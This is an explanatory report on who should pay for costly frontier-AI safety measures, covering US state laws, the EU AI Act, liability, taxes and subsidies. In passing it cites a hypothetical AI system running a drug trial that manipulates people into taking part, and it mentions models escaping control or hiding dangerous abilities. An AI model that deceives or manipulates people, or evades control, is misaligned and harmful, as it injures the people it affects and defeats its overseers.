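# Who pays for costly AI safety measures: public subsidy, company revenue, and funding as a condition for implementation

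## What costly AI safety recommendations are and how they can be paid for

Some of the measures that researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed to make advanced AI systems safer are very expensive. One is an annual outside audit, in which a company that trains AI models hires an independent firm, opens its internal records to that firm, and publishes the findings. Illinois made this a legal duty for the largest developers with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It was the first US state to adopt such a rule, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

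Illinois could instead have paid the auditors out of taxes, or charged all developers and hired the auditors itself. It could also have made audits due only once the legislature had set money aside. Much of the dispute over costly safety measures is about whether developers or the public should pay, and whether a company should have to comply before the money is available.

A costly safety recommendation is a proposed safety or ethical measure that takes a significant amount of a developer's money, computing power, staff or time. These developers are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define frontier models as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

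Compliance cost is what a firm spends or forgoes to meet a requirement, beyond what it would have done anyway, so it depends on the firm's existing practices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The legislators found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the law mainly removes the option to stop, while a large developer that had published nothing has to build the whole process.

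### Five kinds of cost

Reporting takes up staff and lawyers' time. New York's RAISE Act, as finalized by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large developer to write a framework on ten topics and review it every year. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 72 hours. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or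 serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

Testing and auditing are separate jobs. Testers probe a model, for instance to learn whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, while auditors examine the company. The Illinois audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules, so the auditor measures the developer largely against a document the developer wrote. It is unclear how much testing the laws demand. Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither law explicitly mandates any specific test. The costs are fees, staff time and computing power for the tests.

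Security spending mainly protects the model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. The cost depends on the attacker. Keeping out ordinary criminals costs much less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Defending against the latter may require special hardware, guarded buildings and tight limits on which employees can access the weights, and those limits also slow the developer's own researchers. The three state acts require large developers to describe and follow cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, but do not specify a level of protection.

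Computing power for safety research is costly because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next product or serve a customer at the same time. AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost, or lost performance, of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. None of the state acts reserves any share of a developer's computing power for safety work.

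Delaying a release may require little extra spending, but a developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses three months of sales and, if its rivals do not wait, perhaps some customers permanently. The state acts impose no waiting period, so a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model.

Legislators have so far focused on reporting and, in Illinois, auditing. They have not yet had to decide in these statutes who would pay for a mandatory slowdown or a fixed allotment of chips.

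### The economic vocabulary

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a loss that was not included in the model's subscription fee. A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up, and that is hard to keep from people who do not pay. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is a public good, because every competitor of the laboratory that paid for it can use it for free.

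These two ideas lead to different answers about who should pay. The hospital example suggests that the developer should pay for the risks it creates, while the published method gives reason to doubt that any single company would pay for enough of such work. Many safety measures have features of both.

A mandate is a legal duty, such as New York's 72-hour rule for incident reports. An unfunded mandate comes without public money to cover the cost of compliance. Illinois's audit requirement is one, because the developer pays for the audit. American lawyers mostly use the term for duties that a higher level of government places on a lower one, but it also fits duties placed on private firms. A subsidy is public money or a tax reduction that lowers a firm's cost for a safety measure, such as a tax credit for hardening a data center against foreign spies. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry,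 which governments usually spend on overseeing that industry. New York, for example, will divide the cost of administering its AI law among the large frontier developers.

### Who can pay, and who ends up paying

If a developer pays its auditor, its shareholders and investors bear the cost first, by accepting lower profits or, if the company still loses money, by putting in more capital. Customers pay when the developer raises its prices. Taxpayers pay through grants and tax credits, or when a public agency does the work itself. Under a levy, the industry pays jointly. Philanthropic foundations can also pay, most easily for research and evaluation outside the companies.

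Whoever writes the cheque may pass the cost on, and how much depends on the kind of cost. Textbook economics gives a simple case. Suppose a single seller faces demand of a − bp, where p is the price. Each unit of service costs c to provide, plus s for safety, say for screening every request. The seller also pays a fixed safety cost F, such as the audit fee. Its profit is

(p − c − s)(a − bp) − F

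and the price that makes this profit largest is

p = a/(2b) + (c + s)/2.

When s rises by a dollar, the price rises by fifty cents, so the seller and its customers both lose. F does not affect the price, so at least at first, shareholders bear an audit fee that stays the same however much the company sells. If sellers with identical costs compete fiercely, the price moves to c + s and customers pay all of the per-unit cost.

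Real markets fall in between, and who bears the cost can change over time. If fixed costs drive out weaker companies or deter investors, the remaining companies can charge more later. A cost that only one developer bears is harder to pass on, because its customers can switch to a rival without that cost. Uniform rules make it easier for a whole industry to raise prices together.

Taxpayers also cover part of what a developer seems to pay alone, because US companies deduct ordinary business expenses from their taxable profit. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a profitable developer that pays an auditor $1 million owes about $210,000 less in tax. A loss-making developer gets that relief later, if it ever makes a profit. Conversely, when the state subsidises an audit that the company would have bought anyway, the subsidy benefits the company's shareholders. Economists use the term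 "additionality" for the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy.

Paying for a safety measure can also bring influence over it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that state representative Doug Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The lawmakers also wanted to avoid expanding government, which rules out the most obvious alternative.

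### Three meanings of "condition"

People who want safety duties to be conditional on money can mean quite different things by it.

Funding as a condition for implementation can mean that a duty binds only once stated public money has been provided. In California's SB 53, for example, the section that sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, is "operative only upon an appropriation." This condition is easy to miss, and the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists the consortium's report as due by January 1, 2027, without mentioning it. The condition also protects only a state body, not companies. The statute's duties on developers began on January 1, 2026, without a funding condition, and neither New York nor Illinois makes developers' duties conditional on public funding.

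All three states reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The California legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Because the threshold is based on gross revenue rather than profit, a developer that loses billions can still exceed it. Revenue from outside AI also counts, and a small laboratory inside a large corporate group is treated as large.

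A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" on January 1, 2029, and its Illinois audit duty starts 90 days later, at the beginning of April. Frontier developers below that revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

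The last meaning is a company's promise to take a safety measure only if it can afford to, or only if its rivals do the same. For example, a company might say it will hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor has already released a similar one. No legislature sets the terms of such a promise, and the company usually judges for itself whether the condition holds.

Such promises can still become legally binding. The state acts require a large developer to follow its own published framework, with civil penalties if it does not. A developer that promises an unconditional pause in its framework is therefore bound by that promise, though adding "unless our competitors go ahead" appears to make the obligation conditional too. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the material change and a justification within 30 days.

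### What four laws require, and from when

The US state laws share most of their text and differ mostly in deadlines, audits and fees. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized and describes them as a de facto national standard. Another firm, Wiley, complains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York has created another unique state standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description better fits what the statutes require developers to write down.

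The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, implement a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk," the EU's term for the most advanced or influential ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 computing operations, and may count as posing systemic risk above 10^25. The systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue threshold attached.

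| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or other criteria |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework or risk assessment | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025 |
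| Incident reports | January 1, 2026; within 15 days | January 1, 2027; within 72 hours | January 1, 2027; within 72 hours | August 2, 2025 |
| Annual outside audit | None | None | January 1, 2028 | None |
| Levy for the cost of administration | None | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | None |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but the New York act does not. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so compliance costs there could grow without new legislation.

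The EU duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

The United States had no comparable federal statute in late 2026. In September the leaders of six technology companies joined a White House accord under which they are to use independent external auditors, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would as introduced bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group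 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place.

A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard includes third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, told the panel that Keith covered in December 2026 that he did not expect a federal bill to become law within a year.

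## The case that AI developers should pay

The usual reason for charging developers is the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever creates a hazard bears its cost. A frontier developer creates the risk because it decides what to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. The law professor Gabriel Weil also argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers' expertise and inside knowledge of their systems put them in a far better position than regulators to balance safety against innovation. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that, with catastrophic risks, private companies capture the benefits of frontier development while the rest of society and future generations share the danger. A developer that doesn't bear the losses will therefore take risks it would otherwise refuse.

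Suppose a new model would earn its developer $500 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society loses from the release (leaving aside the benefits to customers). A $200 million safeguard would cut the chance of harm to 0.1 percent and the expected harm to $100 million. The release would then yield a net gain of $500 million − $200 million − $100 million = $200 million, so the best outcome is for the developer to buy the safeguard and release the model. A developer that pays for none of the harm will instead skip the safeguard and keep the whole $500 million. Making it pay for all of the harm gives it a reason to buy the safeguard, because releasing the model without it would lose the developer $500 million on average, while releasing the model with it would earn $200 million.

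The developer may pass some of this cost on to its customers, as in the earlier pricing example, where a single seller passed on half of any per-unit safety cost. Weil expects customers to pay part of it. Faivre and Cen argue that a charge on a harmful activity often works by raising prices, which reduces demand. A business that cuts its costs by using a risky model also benefits from the risk, and a higher price gives it a reason to use the model less or find a safer one. This works only if the charge is larger for riskier models, because a flat charge raises the prices of safe and dangerous products equally. Faivre and Cen also warn that the cost could fall on lower-income users or on small firms that build on other companies' models.

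### Strict liability and the judgment-proof problem

The most direct way to apply the principle is to make developers pay for harm after it happens. American courts already do this under negligence law, but only if the victim proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks this standard is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a scam carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew that the model's safeguards were weak.

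Weil therefore wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes a person pay for foreseeable harm from an abnormally dangerous activity, however careful they were. Courts apply it to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. A strictly liable developer has a reason to go beyond standard practice and to hold a model back when the best available safeguards are not good enough.

Courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI developers on their own. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that frontier development could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, but note that judges rarely add to the list of such activities. Judges also typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. Strict liability for AI would probably need a statute, and even then some victims would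 never sue. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

A larger difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm loses at most $10 billion, so it has reason to guard against only a tenth of the harm. More generally, a safeguard that lowers the probability of a harm H by Δp is worth Δp × H to society, but only Δp × W to a developer worth W when W is smaller than H.

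In the example above, this reverses the developer's decision. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to lose 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, and keeps $400 million. With the safeguard, it spends $200 million, expects to lose another $10 million and keeps $290 million, so it skips the safeguard even though the law holds it fully liable.

How much this matters depends on the size of the firm and of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion. At that valuation, Anthropic could pay for the damage from Katrina, but for only about 6 percent of the cost of the pandemic. In practice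 it could pay less, since its shares would presumably collapse after it caused a catastrophe. Liability is weakest against small frontier developers, which the US state laws also exempt from their heavier duties.

### Two ways to extend liability

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company can afford to compensate the victims, but the deception suggests that a similar system could do far more harm. Weil would have the court charge the company for that larger risk as well.

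Whether this works depends on how common near misses are. In the example, the developer's limited wealth leaves $90 billion of the possible harm uncovered. At a probability of 1 percent, the developer can ignore $900 million in expected harm. If near misses are ten times as frequent as catastrophes, a court can restore the full incentive by charging about $9 billion for each, which the developer can just about afford. If they are only twice as frequent, the court would have to charge $45 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to consider approving models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

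Friedman proposes instead a system of shared residual liability, modeled on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. The firm that caused the catastrophe pays what it can, and the other frontier developers split the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is. A competitor with 30 percent of the industry's risk would owe $27 billion of the remaining $90 billion.

This gives victims more money but does not directly change the incentives of the firm that took the risk, which still loses at most $10 billion and still prefers to skip the safeguard. It does change the incentives of the firm's competitors, who now expect to pay $900 million on its behalf if it skips the safeguard and $90 million if it buys it. Buying the safeguard would cost the firm only $110 million, so its competitors could pay it that amount and still expect to be $700 million better off. Friedman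 expects firms to respond with joint safety agreements, shared safety tools and mutual insurance, and suggests an antitrust exemption to let them cooperate.

They might not, because each competitor would prefer that the others pay for the safeguard, and developers closely guard the information their rivals would need to judge a model's risk. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters and AI revenue, which all measure a developer's size rather than its care. Under this formula, a large developer with excellent safeguards would owe more than a small reckless one. The scheme also needs competitors that can pay tens of billions of dollars without going bankrupt themselves.

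Friedman spends more time on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others share the losses. His main remedy is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own funds before anyone else pays. But he also considers helping the firm survive if, for example, it is close to a safety breakthrough. The firm might then have to repay its competitors over time.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, partly because a regulator can require precautions against harms that no company could pay for. Developers would still pay under regulation, but for safeguards in advance rather than for damage afterwards.

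### A third of research budgets

Liability also does little to encourage safety research that is a public good. Weil says developers are likely to underinvest in this research even if they expect to pay for the harm they cause, and he suggests prizes and other public subsidies.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on ensuring safety and ethical use. The research problems include making models honest and robust, understanding how they work internally, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Because the call also addresses public funders, it only partly supports the view that developers should pay.

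Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what these organizations spend on AI capabilities, and cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They do not calculate how much research would be enough, so the one-third figure is better read as a judgment about priorities. They also want governments to hold developers legally accountable for harm that they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

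EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing power in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. That is less than a fifth of what the call asked for. The comparison is rough because computing power is only part of a research budget and a single week may not be typical. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow frontier AI development.

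The industry as a whole shows little sign of having moved closer to a third. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on an index of nine AI companies, in which existential safety was the weakest category. The institute that produced the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk. It graded the companies largely on public information, along with a survey that four of them did not answer.

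Later proposals are more specific about where the resources should come from. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a developer cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of its computing power to 20 percent and allocates 51 percent to customers. This is a much larger change than adding a safety budget, because it is meant to slow the development of new models.

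Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether computing power for safety should come from customers or capability research. Gan models a developer that initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Taking chips from customers reduces their service at once. Taking them from capability research delays better AI models. Research speed in Gan's model varies with the square root of computing power, so halving the research share slows research by only about 29 percent.

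Slower research also makes customers wait longer for chips they may get once development reaches its endpoint and capability research no longer needs them. In Gan's baseline, if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all chips after that point, they lose less service for the same reduction in risk when the next chip for safety comes from customer service rather than capability research. Below that level, they lose less when it comes from capability research.

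Gan then looks at one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a developer like that, taking chips from capability research is cheaper than taking them from customers, even if customers could use every chip that the research later frees. Charging the developer therefore need not mean charging its customers, if the law or the developer specifies which activity shrinks. The result comes from a scenario with assumed risks, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, but the threshold stays the same when Gan assumes 25 percent instead.

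### Competition from abroad

A developer that moves chips out of capability research falls behind any rival that does not. Friedman describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to be careful, even if all would prefer to slow down. A national rule can solve this problem among American companies, but it does not bind foreign developers. If a less careful foreign developer then takes the lead, the rule may increase total risk. To represent a rival that could overtake, Gan limits the delay of any new capability to 12 months, but the model does not include the rival's own decisions.

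The objection is weaker against liability. Weil notes that foreign developers would also be liable if their models harmed people in a country with strict rules, so moving abroad would not fully protect a company that still wanted to sell in that country. But the country's courts can do little to a foreign developer with few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, and accepts that stronger international coordination may be necessary.

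A tax on domestic data centers or profits gives companies a reason to move them abroad. Faivre and Cen observe that a tax on the use of AI services is harder to avoid by relocating. Many governments outside the United States already make sellers collect tax on digital services at the point of sale. An American tax of this kind would apply equally to American and foreign models sold in the United States, but American developers selling abroad would still face untaxed competitors there.

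### Taxing AI companies

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI. A tax can discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, move money from those who gain from AI to those it harms, and pay for government oversight. They see taxation as a supplement to other rules and do not recommend a single design.

For catastrophic risk, a tax has one clear advantage over liability because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion without the safeguard and $100 million with it. A developer worth $10 billion could pay either amount, so it would buy the safeguard. But the government would have to know the probabilities to set the tax. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, the right tax is somewhere between $100 million and $10 billion.

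Faivre and Cen acknowledge that estimates of catastrophic risk are speculative. They suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may suit the dangers of very large models. Such a tax would raise money from the companies that gain the most, but a developer would owe the same tax on the same profit whether or not it had bought a safeguard. A company might also treat paying the tax as permission to continue, which is a particular problem when the harm is irreversible.

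Politicians' proposals to take money from AI companies have mostly aimed to share wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies and place the shares in a public fund, which he estimates would be worth nearly $7 trillion. AP reported that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), written after the release of the bill's text, says the threshold counts gross receipts from all sources and the tax would also reach companies such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell.

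The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that this would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American per year (Reason's headline mistakenly gives this as a monthly figure). Reason objects that the tax would probably lower the valuations his estimate is based on.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Stated uses | Money set aside for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | Large AI companies, in stock | Payments to all Americans, health care, education, housing | None stated |
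| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Technology companies, through contributions | Workers, infrastructure, environmental mitigation | None stated |
| President Trump's "contribution" | Leading AI companies | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (voluntary) | Anthropic, with 5 percent of its shares | Possibly nonprofits, direct payments and help with labor-market disruption | None stated |

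Sanders's bill could still affect safety, because the shares come with votes. A seven-member commission would use them to block company decisions it considered harmful, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. The public, through the fund, would then bear about half the cost of any delay, or roughly $500 million if holding back a model cost the company $1 billion in profit.

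Chow (2026) reports in *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation* that on July 6 President Trump said technology companies would make a contribution to the American people, but he declined to explain what form it might take.

Anthropic announced its own fund in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the stake could grow as the company's value rises. At the $965 billion valuation, 5 percent would be worth about $48 billion. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that stockholders still have to approve the commitment and that the company has said little about which organizations the fund would support. Donations to nonprofits could fund safety research, but Anthropic has not promised that they will.

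## The case that the public should pay

Liability gives a developer a reason to make its own models safer, but much less reason to pay for research that its competitors can use for free. Suppose one of five frontier developers could create a reliable test for whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability, at a cost of $80 million. Once published, the test would save each developer $10 million and lower the expected harm to everyone else by $200 million. The test would be worth $250 million in total, but the developer that paid for it would save only $10 million. Even if all five split the cost, they would spend $80 million to save $50 million.

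Full liability would narrow the gap. If each developer's models account for a fifth of the harm, the test would save each developer another $40 million in damages, bringing its total savings to $50 million. That is still less than the test's $80 million cost, so no developer would pay for it alone. All five would gain by paying $16 million each, but each would gain more if the other four paid. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect this kind of free-riding among countries as well as companies, and conclude that markets may supply too little safety. A government can avoid this problem by paying for the test out of taxes and giving the result away.

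### Shared methods and private safeguards

The public-good argument applies to test methods, basic research on how models work internally, and other knowledge that a competitor can copy at little cost. The developer-pays argument is stronger for filters that block dangerous requests to one company's chatbot and for the staff who respond to that company's incidents. These measures also protect outsiders, but other developers cannot use them, and the risks they address come from the company's own product.

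Some of this research also makes models more capable, which gives developers a commercial reason to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be clearly separated from work on capabilities. They find it much harder to separate research on reliability, or on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a subsidy for reliability research is more likely to fund work that developers would have done anyway.

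Publishing a method also does not make anyone use it. One funder can pay for a new test on everyone's behalf, because a single discovery can be enough to produce it. But one careless developer can still cause a disaster, however good the published methods are. Public research money therefore does not settle whether the law should require developers to adopt the results, or who should pay for adoption.

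### Defending models against foreign states

Model weights belong to one company, so protecting them from foreign spies is not a public good in the same way. One argument for public help is that governments can do things companies can't. A developer can buy secure hardware and hire guards, but it cannot lawfully tap a foreign intelligence service's communications or check job applicants against classified files. It also has too little reason to spend, because it counts only its own losses from a theft, while the whole country may suffer if a hostile state gets the model.

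National security is also a reason for public funding of research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, argues in *AI Forge* (2026) that many AI problems important to national security are underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, adds that competition with rival states pushes developers to focus even more on capabilities, even though more powerful systems make research on controlling them more important.

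None of this means that taxpayers should pay for all of a developer's security, since the developer needs protection against criminals and competitors in any case, and its weights may be its most valuable asset. The developer could reasonably pay for that protection while the government supplies intelligence, vets staff, and perhaps pays part of the extra cost of stopping a foreign state. These costs would be hard to separate in practice, because the same locked building keeps out both criminals and spies.

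### Who loses if the research fails

Governments can pay for safety work in several ways, which differ most in who loses money when the work fails. Suppose the $80 million test has only a 40 percent chance of working. It is still worth trying, because the expected benefit is 40 percent of $250 million, or $100 million. The table shows who bears the loss if the test fails, assuming computing power makes up half of the cost.

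| Instrument | Who chooses the research | Taxpayers' loss | Developer's or researchers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant for the full cost | Funder, from proposals | $80 million | None |
| Public computing power | Funder, from proposals | $40 million | $40 million |
| 25 percent tax credit | Developer | $20 million | $60 million |
| Procurement preference | Developer, to meet the buyer's standard | None | $80 million |
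| Advance market commitment | Anyone who tries to meet the target | None | $80 million |

A tax credit is a poor way to fund a test like this. The developer expects to gain only $4 million from the project (40 percent of $10 million), so a credit would have to cover 95 percent of the cost for the developer to break even. A 25 percent credit changes the developer's decision only for research that is worth at least three quarters of its cost to the company. It therefore suits work that almost pays for itself, such as making a commercial model harder to manipulate.

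A procurement preference means a government favors suppliers that meet a safety standard. Taxpayers lose nothing if a developer tries to meet the standard and fails, though the government may pay more or get a weaker product when it turns down other suppliers. The preference works best for features of the product the government buys. It rewards a published method only if publishing counts toward the standard.

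Under an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a result if someone produces it. The test costs $80 million and has a 40 percent chance of success, so the government would have to promise about $200 million to make it worth attempting. On average this costs taxpayers the same as a grant, but they pay only if the test succeeds. The researchers have to find the $80 million upfront, which is possible for a large developer but not for most university groups.

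The government must also define success before it makes the promise. For a vaccine, it can specify the results required in a clinical trial. A test for hidden abilities in an AI model is much harder to specify, because a model with a well-hidden ability may look the same as one without it. A commitment would be easier to write for software with mathematically proven security properties, since a computer can check the proof.

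### Catalytic regulation

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel combines several of these instruments in a proposal for governments to reward safety instead of penalizing its absence. He would give developers a tax credit for safety research, and their customers a credit for using AI services that pass a safety certification. In his example, a business would get back 10 percent of what it spends on a certified model. Foreign developers could also qualify, so the credit might influence companies that American law does not otherwise reach.

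Developers that lead on safety would also join an "AI Safety Charter", which would give them priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Arbel compares the charter to Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The last incentive he proposes is prestige, from a public leaderboard for safety and a presidential medal for about three organizations a year.

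Arbel's main precedent for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. He argues that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks AI developers also have money but spend too little of it on safety. His example is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1 to 2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the act also gave companies seven years of exclusive rights to sell an orphan drug, while a developer that publishes a safety method has nothing comparable to sell.

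Arbel partly addresses this with patents. The inventor of a safety method would have to license it to competitors on fair terms for a modest royalty. In the example of the $80 million test, even royalties equal to everything the other four developers save would bring the inventor only $40 million, on top of its own saving of $10 million. The inventor would still receive nothing for the $200 million benefit to everyone else.

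Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group Haykel writes for, has a more detailed proposal for a tax credit. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety policy. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

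The value of the credit depends on details that the group has not settled. Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income that spends $40 million on qualifying research. He calculates a credit of $10 million but describes it as income on which the developer pays no tax. A true credit would cut the developer's tax bill by $10 million. Exempting $10 million of income would save it only $2.1 million at the federal rate of 21 percent, or about 5 percent of its research spending. Haykel suggests that a developer operating at a loss could receive the credit in cash or sell it to another company.

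The rule on increased spending could also work badly. Haykel applies the 25 percent to the full $40 million, so a developer that had spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for adding $1 million. If the credit covered only the increase, the developer would get $250,000. That would cost taxpayers far less, but it would give nothing to a company that already spends heavily and wants to maintain that level.

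Arbel also thinks incentives can pass even though the federal government strongly opposes new regulation, because senators wouldn't have to vote for restrictions on American companies. He expects incentives to show which safety practices work, which would make later mandates easier to write. Courts could then treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases.

The record supports the political claim only in part. California had already passed its mandate when Arbel wrote in April 2026, and Illinois required annual audits less than three months later. At the federal level, where mandates have stalled, tax credits have not done much better. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation was starting to push Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget reconciliation package (Axios, 2025). More than a year later, Arbel was still presenting a safety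 credit as a new proposal. A credit reduces federal revenue and needs a vote in Congress, so it can fail even if nobody objects to its purpose.

Direct research funding fits his claim better. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for fewer barriers to AI development but also told DARPA to start a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack (DARPA, 2026). The administration was therefore willing to pay for safety research even though it opposed safety mandates.

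### Public money so far

That program is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced on June 1, 2026. It is meant to bring together universities, government and frontier AI companies. Eight of these companies attended a workshop in January to help choose the research problems. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) puts individual awards at $750,000 to $3 million. The consultancy EverGlade expects participants to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably under open-source licenses (*DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*).

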